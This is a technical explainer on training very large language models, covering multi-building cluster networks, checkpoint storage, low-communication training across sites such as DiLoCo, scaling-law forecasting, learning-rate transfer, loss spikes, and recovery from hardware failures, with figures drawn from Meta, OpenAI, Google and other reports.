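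Balancing traffic across paths can't help if a chip's only link to the network is slow. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, simulated 16 chips and cut the capacity of one chip's link by 50% to 88%. With a fixed plan for exchanging data, the whole group slowed to the speed of that link. Recalculating the plan for the new conditions made the exchange up to 7.1 times faster. Such slowdowns can last more than an hour and are harder to notice than a complete failure.

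### Connecting 100,000 chips in several buildings

A single building rarely has enough power for 100,000 chips. To assemble a cluster of 129,000 H100s, Meta emptied five neighbouring data centres, dug trenches for new fibre and quadrupled the network capacity, according to Converge Digest.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network for clusters of this size. One layer of switches connects the chips in a rack, a second connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones in a building. The third-layer switches in each building also connect directly to those in every other building. The links between zones and between buildings are oversubscribed by 1:2.8, so if all chips sent data across them at once, each would get about 18 of its 50 gigabytes per second.

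| Location of the two chips | Latency compared with the same rack | What Meta sends over these links |
|---|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 | Traffic within a replica |
| Different racks in one zone | 7 times | Traffic within a replica |
| Different zones in one building | 15 times | Gradients between replicas, and traffic within a replica too large for one zone |
| Different buildings | 30 times | Gradients between replicas only |

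Latency is the main reason for keeping each replica in one place. In Meta's layout for Llama 3.1, each chip took part in roughly 500 tensor-parallel exchanges per step (4 for each of 8 layers in each of 16 microbatches) and had to wait for every one. Replicas exchange gradients only once per step.

Salpekar and colleagues tested the design on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. They divided the chips into 12 replicas of 8,192, each training a copy of the same model with several trillion parameters. Every chip exchanged gradients only with the 11 chips that held the same part of the model in the other replicas.

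These 12 chips formed a ring. Each one added its own gradients to the data it received and passed the result to its neighbour, until every chip had the full sum. With N chips this takes 2N − 2 rounds, so 12 chips need 22. Meta had moved away from rings in parts of its 2024 clusters because so many rounds are slow when latency matters. It still chose a ring between buildings because each chip sends to only one other at a time, which puts less strain on the oversubscribed links.

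The amount of data is small. If the model had 3 trillion parameters, each chip would hold gradients for about 370 million of them, or 0.7 gigabytes at 16 bits. In a ring of 12, each chip would send 1.3 gigabytes. At 18 gigabytes per second, that would take less than a tenth of a second, while a step took about 20 seconds.

The chips reached about 450 teraFLOP/s each, compared with 400 for Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips. The models and software were different, and Meta could run only one short experiment at full size, but spreading the run over four buildings evidently did not make it slow. Hardware failures were a much larger problem than the network's speed.

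Meta's next cluster, Prometheus in Ohio, covers several buildings and will need 1 gigawatt. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes an additional switch layer that joins buildings and whole regions. A pair of regions can exchange 16 to 48 petabits per second, enough for 40,000 to 120,000 chips to send at 50 gigabytes per second each. The links from the buildings' networks into this layer are typically oversubscribed by about 4.5:1.

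Long cables also require switches with more memory. Light takes about 50 microseconds to travel 10 kilometres through fibre, so when a switch signals a sender that far away to pause, data keeps arriving for another 100 microseconds. On an 800-gigabit link, the switch needs room for 10 megabytes of incoming data. At 100 kilometres, it needs room for 100 megabytes per link. Meta therefore uses switches with deep buffers on its longest routes, and it plans to connect regions hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

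### Storage

Reading training text takes very little bandwidth. At the 4.65 bytes per token implied by Gherghescu and colleagues' figures, Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens take up about 73 terabytes. A batch of 17 million tokens is 79 megabytes, and the cluster read about 13 megabytes of text per second. Images and video need much more bandwidth.

Saving the model puts more load on the storage system than reading text does. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which a run can restart, takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 4.9 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. Salpekar and colleagues' system saves one every 100 steps. At Llama's 6 seconds per step, that would average 8 gigabytes per second, about 600 times the rate for text. Only one replica has to write the model, since the others hold identical copies.

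The data also arrives in bursts. Meta's storage for Llama 3 could sustain 2 terabytes per second and peak at 7, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. At the sustained rate, a full checkpoint would take about 2.5 seconds to write. If the chips wrote at a tenth of that rate and had to stop training while writing, a checkpoint every ten minutes would take up 4% of the training time.

### Training at several sites

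Some runs need more chips than any one site can power. Gherghescu and colleagues found no single location in the United States that could supply a data centre of about 5 gigawatts without new power lines, so they proposed splitting it between the east and west coasts.

Data parallelism is the natural way to divide a run between sites. Each site adds up the gradients of its own replicas, then exchanges only the totals. For a model of 405 billion parameters, the total is 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per value. If two sites exchanged it every 6 seconds, the connection would have to carry about 1.1 terabits per second in each direction. This is far more than an ordinary internet connection can carry, but well within what a large cloud company can provide. According to *Multicluster training*, a page of notes on large training systems, Microsoft says its network between AI data centres can carry up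 to 400 terabits per second.

Distance adds delay, but not a prohibitive amount. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to cross the United States and back, while the backward pass in Gherghescu and colleagues' example takes 290 milliseconds per layer. They concluded that training across the country was technically possible, but their calculation assumes a network without congestion. They wrote that in practice such training would need a new transport protocol that uses many paths at once.

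Google has trained Gemini across several sites, each with several clusters. *Multicluster training* explains that Google grouped its own TPU chips into units of 4,096, put a copy of the model on each unit, and used data parallelism between units. Training remained synchronous across all the sites.

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company needed more compute than one cluster could offer and had to change how it managed the state of the run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) says that the model was trained on Microsoft Azure "supercomputers", but doesn't give their locations or the speed lost by combining them. The clusters may have been close together. A later paper on power by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia staff describes large jobs that fill several data centres on the same electricity grid.

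### Exchanging updates less often

A developer without terabit connections can let the sites work separately for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site, or learner, starts from the same parameters θ and trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. The learners then compare how far each has moved and average the differences:

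Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

M is the number of learners and θₘ is the parameters that learner m has reached. A second training algorithm treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters, from which all the learners continue. This algorithm has momentum, which means it carries over part of its previous updates, and it gives much better models than simply averaging the parameters.

DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, but the learners still send the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, splits the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. With H = 24, the connection between the two sites in the earlier example would need to carry about 45 gigabits per second instead of 1,100.

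Both versions make every learner wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, so a slow or broken learner no longer stops the rest. Learners send fragments to a central program, which waits briefly, combines whatever has arrived and returns the result. Learners that processed more text, and did so in fewer steps, count for more in the average.

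*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this method needed 0.84 gigabits per second in a simulation with eight data centres, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Google also used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. On connections this slow, conventional training spends most of its time waiting, so the advantage would be much smaller between sites with fast fibre.

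The method also makes it easier to borrow idle chips. In one test, the researchers doubled the number of learners for half of the run's computation. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time, while ordinary data parallelism took 102%, because moving the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients with them took slightly more time than the extra chips saved.

The loss in quality appears to be small. The table compares models trained with ordinary data parallelism to models trained with eight decoupled learners, all without simulated hardware failures.

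| Model and test | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens: text average | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| 2 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens: text average | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens: text average | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| The same 5-billion model after post-training: MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| The same 5-billion model after post-training: GSM8K (mathematics) | 23.8 | 35.4 |

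The averages differ by less than a point, and a longer run removed the 2-billion-parameter model's small deficit. Scores after post-training differed more, with some higher and some lower. The knowledge score was also about 3 points lower in a third model, trained with simulated failures, so the drop may be real.

Using 16 learners instead of 8 lowered a small model's average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 33.6, though the researchers expect larger models and longer runs to reduce the gap. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), by another group, tested a DiLoCo variant on a small open-source chatbot project. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that the variant did worse than data parallelism even before post-training.

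Other researchers are trying to reduce the traffic further. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports up to 16 times less traffic than the original DiLoCo. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact agreement among all the learners with partial mixing that keeps them close to one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compressed the numbers in each update from 16 bits to 4 with only 0.09% more loss, but compressing them to 2 bits raised the loss by 32%.

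These methods remain far from frontier scale. The largest run in the table used about 3e22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the worked example. Other groups have trained models with more parameters over slow connections. One of these, Covenant-72B, trained over the internet in 2026, has 72 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

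## Testing the plan with smaller runs

Trying seven learning rates on the full example run would occupy the cluster for 14 months and cost about $340 million at rental prices. A run with a ten-thousandth of the compute costs about $5,000, so developers choose settings on small models and use the results to predict how the large model will turn out.

Engineers can also check the large run against the prediction. A loss of 1.95 means little by itself, but if they expected 1.88, something may be wrong with the settings, data or software.

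### Fitting a curve and extending it

The usual formula for such a forecast is

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

As in Hoffmann's formula, E is the part of the loss that more compute can't remove, and a and b are fitted constants. Each test model's ratio of parameters to tokens should be close to the best for its compute, as the large model's will be.

Suppose a developer trains three small models and gets the losses in the first three rows below. The numbers are invented, but the rate of improvement is realistic.

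| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Part above E = 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14e19 | 3.20 | 1.50 |
| 3.14e20 | 2.75 | 1.05 |
| 3.14e21 | 2.435 | 0.735 |
| 3.14e25 (forecast) | 1.88 | 0.18 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.45 and the second by 0.315, which is 70% as much. If each further increase brings 70% of the previous gain, the remaining gains add up to 0.735, so E is 2.435 − 0.735, or 1.70. Reaching the example run's compute takes four more tenfold increases, which shrink the loss above E from 0.735 to 0.735 × 0.7⁴, or 0.18. The forecast loss is therefore 1.88. The three test runs together use about 0.01% of the example run's compute.

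Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the middle model's loss had been 2.76 instead of 2.75, the same calculation would give a forecast of 1.79. So developers fit the curve to many runs.

The prediction also depends on the choice of formula. A power law without E, drawn through the last two runs, would predict a loss of 1.50, which is lower than E. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and reports that nearly all of those without E have an exponent of about 0.05. For the part of the loss above E, it gives an exponent of about 0.154, which corresponds to the 70% in the example. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the fitted law also depends on which range of compute and which training curves the researchers include.

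### What OpenAI could and couldn't forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI fitted this formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, so a model could not score well by memorizing it. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI published a chart comparing the predicted and actual loss, but not the size of the error.

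Loss alone doesn't tell a developer which tasks a model will be able to do. OpenAI therefore also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly follows a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

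Here α and k are positive constants, so the pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. Most predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This method works only with problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once loss falls below a certain threshold. If every test model's loss is above that threshold, their scores on those tasks can't be used to predict how a larger model will perform.

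A trend can also reverse. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better.

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4.5. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company had projected the model's performance from all its earlier models and was seeing the same returns from scaling as before (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). But a member of the team said the model had many nuanced abilities that nobody had anticipated.

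### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A forecast assumes that the large model's settings are as good as the small models'. The learning rate is the hardest setting to get right. If it is slightly too low, the final loss is a little worse, but if it is too high, training can become unstable.

The best learning rate usually changes with a model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. In most layers, each output is a sum over these values. A training step tends to push the terms of the sum in the same direction, so in a model 16 times as wide, the same learning rate would change the output about 16 times as much. The learning rate in those layers should therefore be a sixteenth as large. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token instead of computing such a sum, so its learning rate can stay the same.

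Maximal update parametrization (μP) gives rules of this kind for each type of layer. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned it into a way of tuning large models. The developer sets up the large model according to the rules, tunes a smaller version and copies its settings to the large one. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

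Several later studies found conditions under which the method fails or needs changes:

- Weight decay has to be independent of the learning rate. In the usual version, a lower learning rate also weakens the decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that this spoils the transfer in longer runs.
- The best settings change when a model trains on more text. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) proposes adjustments for this and for changes in depth and batch size.
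- New designs need new rules. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, derived what they believe are the first for grouped-query attention, a common design in which attention heads share keys and values to save memory.
- Transfer can make results worse. *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) describes an unusual type of language model for which settings carried from 400 million to 1.7 billion parameters gave a higher loss than leaving them unadjusted.

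The theory behind μP doesn't fully explain why μP works. It assumes a very wide model trained for relatively few steps, whereas in real runs the number of steps is much larger than the model's width. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard setup. Nearly all the benefit came from the higher learning rate in the embedding layer. Making only that change to the standard setup worked about as well as μP.

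A developer can instead fit a formula for the learning rate itself. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at seven learning rates and found

best learning rate = 38.5 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N and D again stand for parameters and tokens. They then trained two models with 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, one with the fitted learning rate and one with settings transferred by an extended version of μP. The first did consistently better on English and Chinese exam questions. Unlike Kalra and Barkeshli, they found no significant benefit from giving the embedding layer its own learning rate. The two teams used different designs and tuning methods, so a developer would have to test this on its own model. Even Zhou's larger models used only about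 an eight-thousandth of the example run's compute.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, gives a similar formula. In its small tests, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. If a hundredfold increase in compute makes both the model and the dataset ten times larger, this rule lowers the learning rate to 32% of its previous value, and Zhou's formula lowers it to 27%.

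The institute also used small models to choose the batch size for its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It first considered about 67 million tokens per step. In scaled-down tests on three model sizes, halving the batch lowered the training loss by 3 to 5%, so the institute chose 34 million. The tests support this choice only weakly, because on text the models had not seen, the improvement was at most about 1%, and one model did slightly worse.

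### Loss spikes and number formats

Even with good settings, the loss can suddenly jump. Google saw about 20 such spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model released in 2022. Its engineers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no spike when the engineers trained on them starting from a different checkpoint, so a spike depended on the state of the model as well as the data.

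Meta had more trouble with OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, and published its engineers' logbook in 2022. When the loss rose and did not recover, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

Meta trained OPT-175B using FP16, a 16-bit number format that cannot hold a number above 65,504. A larger result overflows and becomes infinite, and the loss may then turn into "not a number". Very small gradients round to zero. To avoid this, the software multiplies the loss by a large scale factor before calculating gradients. After an overflow, it skips the update and reduces the factor. The engineers noticed that the factor collapsed towards zero when training became unstable, so they restarted from points before the factor had collapsed.

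Most developers now use BF16, another 16-bit format. It covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers, so overflow is rare, but it stores fewer digits. Near 200, for instance, BF16 can represent only whole numbers.

Rounding numbers to BF16 can ruin a run that has looked healthy for weeks. A model's last layer gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same amount to all of them should leave the probabilities unchanged. But BF16 rounds larger numbers more coarsely, so logits of 200.3 and 199.8 both become 200. The first token should be 1.65 times as likely as the second, but after rounding they are equally likely.

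Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that AdamW, the most common training algorithm, can make the logits drift in this way. AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, so the changes don't cancel out across the vocabulary. In one experiment, two models with 404 million parameters had nearly the same loss for most of training, until the loss of the one with the higher learning rate began to rise and never came back down. In another experiment, models with less precise last layers failed sooner, while one with a 32-bit last layer remained stable.

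The researchers also tested remedies for brief spikes. Skipping the batches that triggered them only postponed the next spike. Adding adjustable scaling to the model's normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers at a standard size, greatly reduced the spikes. All these experiments used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and deliberately high learning rates, so the results may not apply to the largest runs. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats the cause of spikes in large runs as an open question.

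| Problem | What engineers see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Brief spike | Loss jumps within a few steps and often recovers | Wait, or restart from an earlier checkpoint and skip data; change the normalization |
| Overflow | Loss suddenly becomes infinite or "not a number" | Skip the update and reduce the scale factor; use BF16 |
| Growing rounding error | Loss looks normal for most of the run, then rises steadily | Calculate the last layer in 32 bits; penalize large logits; use a different training algorithm for the last layer |

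Penalizing large logits is also known as z-loss. Google introduced it with PaLM, and it has since become a standard safeguard.

### Spikes in the K2-Horizon runs

The Institute of Foundation Models counted every spike in its six runs, including those on branches of training that it later discarded. It compared the loss at each step with the recent median:

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of recent losses from their running median, so z measures how unusual a loss is compared with normal fluctuations. A spike starts when z exceeds 5. In the table, a rollback means going back more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints.

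| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion (mixture of experts) | 450,000 | 154 | 222 | 40 |

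The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the smaller one needed more than three times as many rollbacks. The data alone can't explain this difference, and a stable run at one size doesn't guarantee a stable run at another.

A monitoring program checked the largest model's loss every 30 minutes and restarted training from a recent checkpoint if the loss stayed too high for ten steps. This didn't always work. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The program restarted the run from step 199,500, but spikes recurred at almost the same place until engineers went back to step 196,000. Soon afterwards, the program restarted the run more than forty times from step 200,500, and training got past the problem only after a rollback to step 200,000. The institute set no limit on repeated restarts because engineers can use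 them to identify a suspect checkpoint.

Engineers had little warning of these spikes. The gradients grew only in the last ten steps before a spike, and that growth may already have been part of it.

The learning rate probably affected when spikes occurred. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the same institute, reports that the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, while the learning rate was gradually falling. Spikes continued much later in the five K2-Horizon models that kept a constant learning rate. The smallest K2-Horizon model, whose learning rate fell, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training.

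The institute also compared the loss curves of the four models that trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. When it divided each curve by its final loss, the curves almost coincided, even though the models differed nearly tenfold in size. A developer could therefore check a large run early by dividing its losses by its forecast final loss and comparing the result with a small model's scaled curve. But the comparison left out the largest K2-Horizon model, and even that model's pre-training took only about a fifteenth of the example run's compute.

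### How OpenAI rehearsed GPT-4.5

Small models can't reveal every problem that appears on a large cluster, so OpenAI also rehearsed GPT-4.5's training with several very large runs, which it calls "derisking runs". Members of the team described them in a recorded conversation that Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarizes and quotes. Preparations began about a year before the final run. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *Behind GPT-4.5*, OpenAI started from a configuration it knew to be stable and added new features one at a time. It then checked whether each improvement persisted as the runs got larger, because some changes that help a small model have no effect on a large one or make it worse.

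OpenAI still launched the final run with unresolved problems. The team said it almost always does so, because fixing everything first would delay a run unreasonably. Engineers kept improving the system during training, and some of their changes helped more than expected. Mark Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops its large runs to diagnose a problem and then restarts them, as it had with GPT-4.

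One bug in OpenAI's run took a long time to find. It caused several symptoms that looked like separate bugs, including crashes that occurred only once every hundred to thousand steps. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in the summation function of PyTorch, the software library on which much AI training depends. OpenAI's run used a path through the code that most users never reach, and there the function accessed the wrong part of memory. Fixing the bug removed all the symptoms.

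Rehearsals can easily miss such a fault. If a bug occurs once every thousand steps on 100,000 chips, and every chip is equally likely to trigger it, it would occur only once every 100,000 steps in a test on 1,000 chips. Faulty hardware can cause similar symptoms. In the 2024 talk *Predictable Scaling and Infrastructure*, OpenAI engineer Cai calls silent data corruption "disturbingly common" and notes that engineers sometimes can't reproduce it. OpenAI therefore built tools to help distinguish hardware faults from software bugs.

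### A checklist before launch

| What the developer should know | Evidence to have |
|---|---|
| The expected final loss | A scaling law fitted to many small runs, and a successful forecast of a larger rehearsal |
| Which abilities it can forecast | Pass rates on tasks that smaller models sometimes solve |
| The learning rate, weight decay and batch size | Tests at several model sizes and training lengths, confirmed on a larger model left out of the fit |
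| Whether each new feature still helps at scale | Rehearsals that add one change at a time |
| Whether the number format is precise enough | A long test alongside a 32-bit version, with measurements of logit size and rounding error |
| How to respond to a spike | Tested alarms and restarts, and a rule for when to go back further |
| Whether the software works correctly on the full system | A large rehearsal on the same hardware and code, with an explanation for every recurring crash |
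| Which problems remain | A list of known faults, with a reason why each can wait until after launch |

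## Keeping the run going when hardware fails

At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1 405B, the 62-day example run would stop unexpectedly about 480 times. Each time, engineers or their software must find the broken part, restart the job and repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. Larger clusters stop more often and take longer to restart. With 100,000 chips, a developer could lose more than half of its computing time.

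### Why larger clusters fail more often

A synchronous run continues only while every chip works. Suppose that each chip, together with its share of the server and network, fails at random λ times per hour on average. The chance that it survives for t hours is e^(−λt), so the chance that all N chips survive is e^(−Nλt). A single part that failed N times as often would give the same result. The average time between interruptions is therefore

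M = 1 / (N × λ)

Doubling the number of chips halves the average time between failures. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, checked this against 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. Jobs on 8 chips ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 chips ran for 7.9 hours. The time between failures was 145 times shorter with 128 times as many chips.

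During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. That is only about one interruption every 5.8 years for each chip and its share of the other hardware. Meta also interrupted the run 47 times for planned maintenance and updates. Automation handled nearly all of these events, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. Since effective training time stayed above 90%, the run lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average.

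Salpekar and colleagues give similar records for a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips.

| Cause | Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 chips | Later run, about 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| The chip's main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
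| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Communication timeout | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Silent data corruption (later run: also other numerical errors) | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Storage drive | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Other | 62 (15%) | 97 (14%) |
| **Total** | **419** | **678** |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts. Meta printed 30.1% for faulty chips in the Llama run, which doesn't match its count of 148. In both runs, Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty chips were much less common in the later run because Meta had fixed specific defects and removed malfunctioning chips more aggressively. The later run had an effective training time of 95 to 97% and 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Llama.

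A developer can lower λ considerably by removing a few bad machines. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, the AI company Imbue's account of setting up 4,088 H100s, advises expecting about 3% of machines to break each week on new hardware. Most of these breakdowns come from a few machines that fail repeatedly until someone repairs them properly. Imbue therefore tested every machine and built up a set that it knew to be reliable. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that in a cluster of 63 servers, three accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job.

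Kokolis and colleagues call such servers "lemon nodes". Ordinary health checks missed them, so the researchers looked for servers with a long record of failed jobs and repair requests. They found 24 in the larger cluster. These made up only 1.2% of the cluster but affected 13% of daily jobs. Detecting lemon nodes cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more chips from 14% to 4%.

### How often to save a checkpoint

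Frequent saving reduces the work that the chips have to repeat after a failure, but it takes time itself. If the chips pause for w minutes to save and do so every T minutes, they spend a share w/T of their time saving. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the share of time lost to repeated work is T/(2M). The total is

share of time lost = w/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the best interval:

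T = √(2 × w × M)

Engineers know this as the Young–Daly formula. The table applies it to pauses of 30 and 3 seconds.

| | One failure every 3 hours | One failure every 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval with a 30-second pause | 13 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 7% | 24% |
| Best interval with a 3-second pause | 4 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 2% | 7% |

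Making the pause for saving the model ten times shorter cuts the lost time by a factor of about three. One way to shorten the pause is to copy the model into the servers' ordinary memory, then write it to storage while training continues. Kokolis and colleagues calculated that a job on about 12,000 chips in their larger cluster would need either pauses of around 10 seconds or a failure rate about six times lower to reach 90% effective training time.

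The formula leaves out restart time. With a failure every 3 hours, a 30-second pause and a 5-minute restart, effective training time is about 90% of the total, similar to what Meta achieved with Llama. The approximation is poor when restarts take up much of the time between failures, as they can with 100,000 chips.

### Why restarts take longer on larger clusters

Salpekar and colleagues measured each part of a full restart on up to 98,000 chips. A job that gives up all its machines and requests new ones can wait five minutes to get them. Keeping a few spare machines ready avoids most of that wait. Reopening the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and load data.

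Connecting the chips once took far longer. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that ByteDance's system took 1,047 seconds to connect only 2,048 chips, partly because the software made all the chips wait for each other every time it set up a communication group. ByteDance reduced the time to under 5 seconds, and to under 30 seconds on more than 10,000 chips. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), another Meta paper, reports setting up connections up to 11 times faster than with Nvidia's standard software. Even so, connecting the chips remained a large part of restart time at that scale.

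In total, a full restart took up to 10 minutes on about 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, which leaves 8 minutes for training:

(18 − 10) / 18 = 44%

The 44% figure leaves out the time spent saving progress and repeating lost work. With a 30-second pause to save every 4 minutes, these would lower it to about 29%. The calculation also assumes that failures are evenly spaced. If they come at random, some happen during a restart and add less than 10 minutes, which would raise the 44% to about 57%. Either way, restarting the whole cluster wastes a large share of its capacity.

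### Restarting only one copy of the model

Salpekar and colleagues instead restart only the replica with the broken part. In their test on 98,000 chips, when one of the 12 replicas fails, the other 11 continue with a smaller batch.

The difficult part is keeping the replicas consistent. A chip may fail during the gradient exchange, when only some of the other chips have received the full sum. The chips within each surviving replica therefore check whether they have all received it. If they have, the replica updates its parameters. Otherwise, it discards the gradients and repeats the step. A replica that falls a step behind catches up the same way as a newly repaired one.

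Suppose the healthy replicas are about to train step 100. The returning replica copies the parameters they had after step 99 and does no training during step 100. At the end of the step, it contributes a gradient of zero, so it doesn't change the sum, and receives the same sum as the others. All 12 replicas then make the same update and start step 101 together. The healthy replicas rarely have to wait, because copying the parameters usually takes less time than a training step.

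Meta had to write its own software for exchanging gradients between replicas. In Nvidia's standard library, the GPUs control communication, and they aren't suited to complicated decisions such as which connections to drop after a failure. Meta's version makes these decisions on the servers' CPUs and still uses the GPUs to move the data. It was about as fast as Nvidia's library.

Smaller replicas would reduce the capacity lost in each failure. But every replica has to hold the full model and its training state, so smaller ones need more memory per chip. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved some of the training state into the servers' ordinary memory.

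Rebuilding a replica still takes 10 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the time when all training stops at only 3 minutes. For the other 7 minutes, 11 of the 12 replicas keep working. Effective training time is then

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%, but its result of 80% is correct.

The 3-minute figure is partly a projection. When the researchers shut down one replica among the 98,000 chips, training stopped for about 3 minutes, and it stopped for another 100 seconds when the replica returned. The system took 60 seconds to notice the failure. A bug and a feature that prevents sudden changes in power use each added 45 seconds. Meta fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power-related delay, but had not yet repeated the test at full size. With the measured delays, the same calculation gives an effective training time of 72%.

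### Whether the smaller batches harm the model

Training with a missing replica changes the amount of data in each step, which could affect the finished model. The full-size experiment was too short to show any such effect, so Meta tested model quality on 256 H100s. It trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens and began removing replicas after 200 billion.

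In the harshest test, two failures occurred per 11,000 steps, and each removed three replicas for 4,000 steps. The training loss and the results on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text fluctuated for a while but ended up close to those of an undisturbed run. Lowering the learning rate while replicas were missing reduced the fluctuations. The best rule multiplied the rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working, which lowers it by about 4% when 11 of 12 replicas remain.

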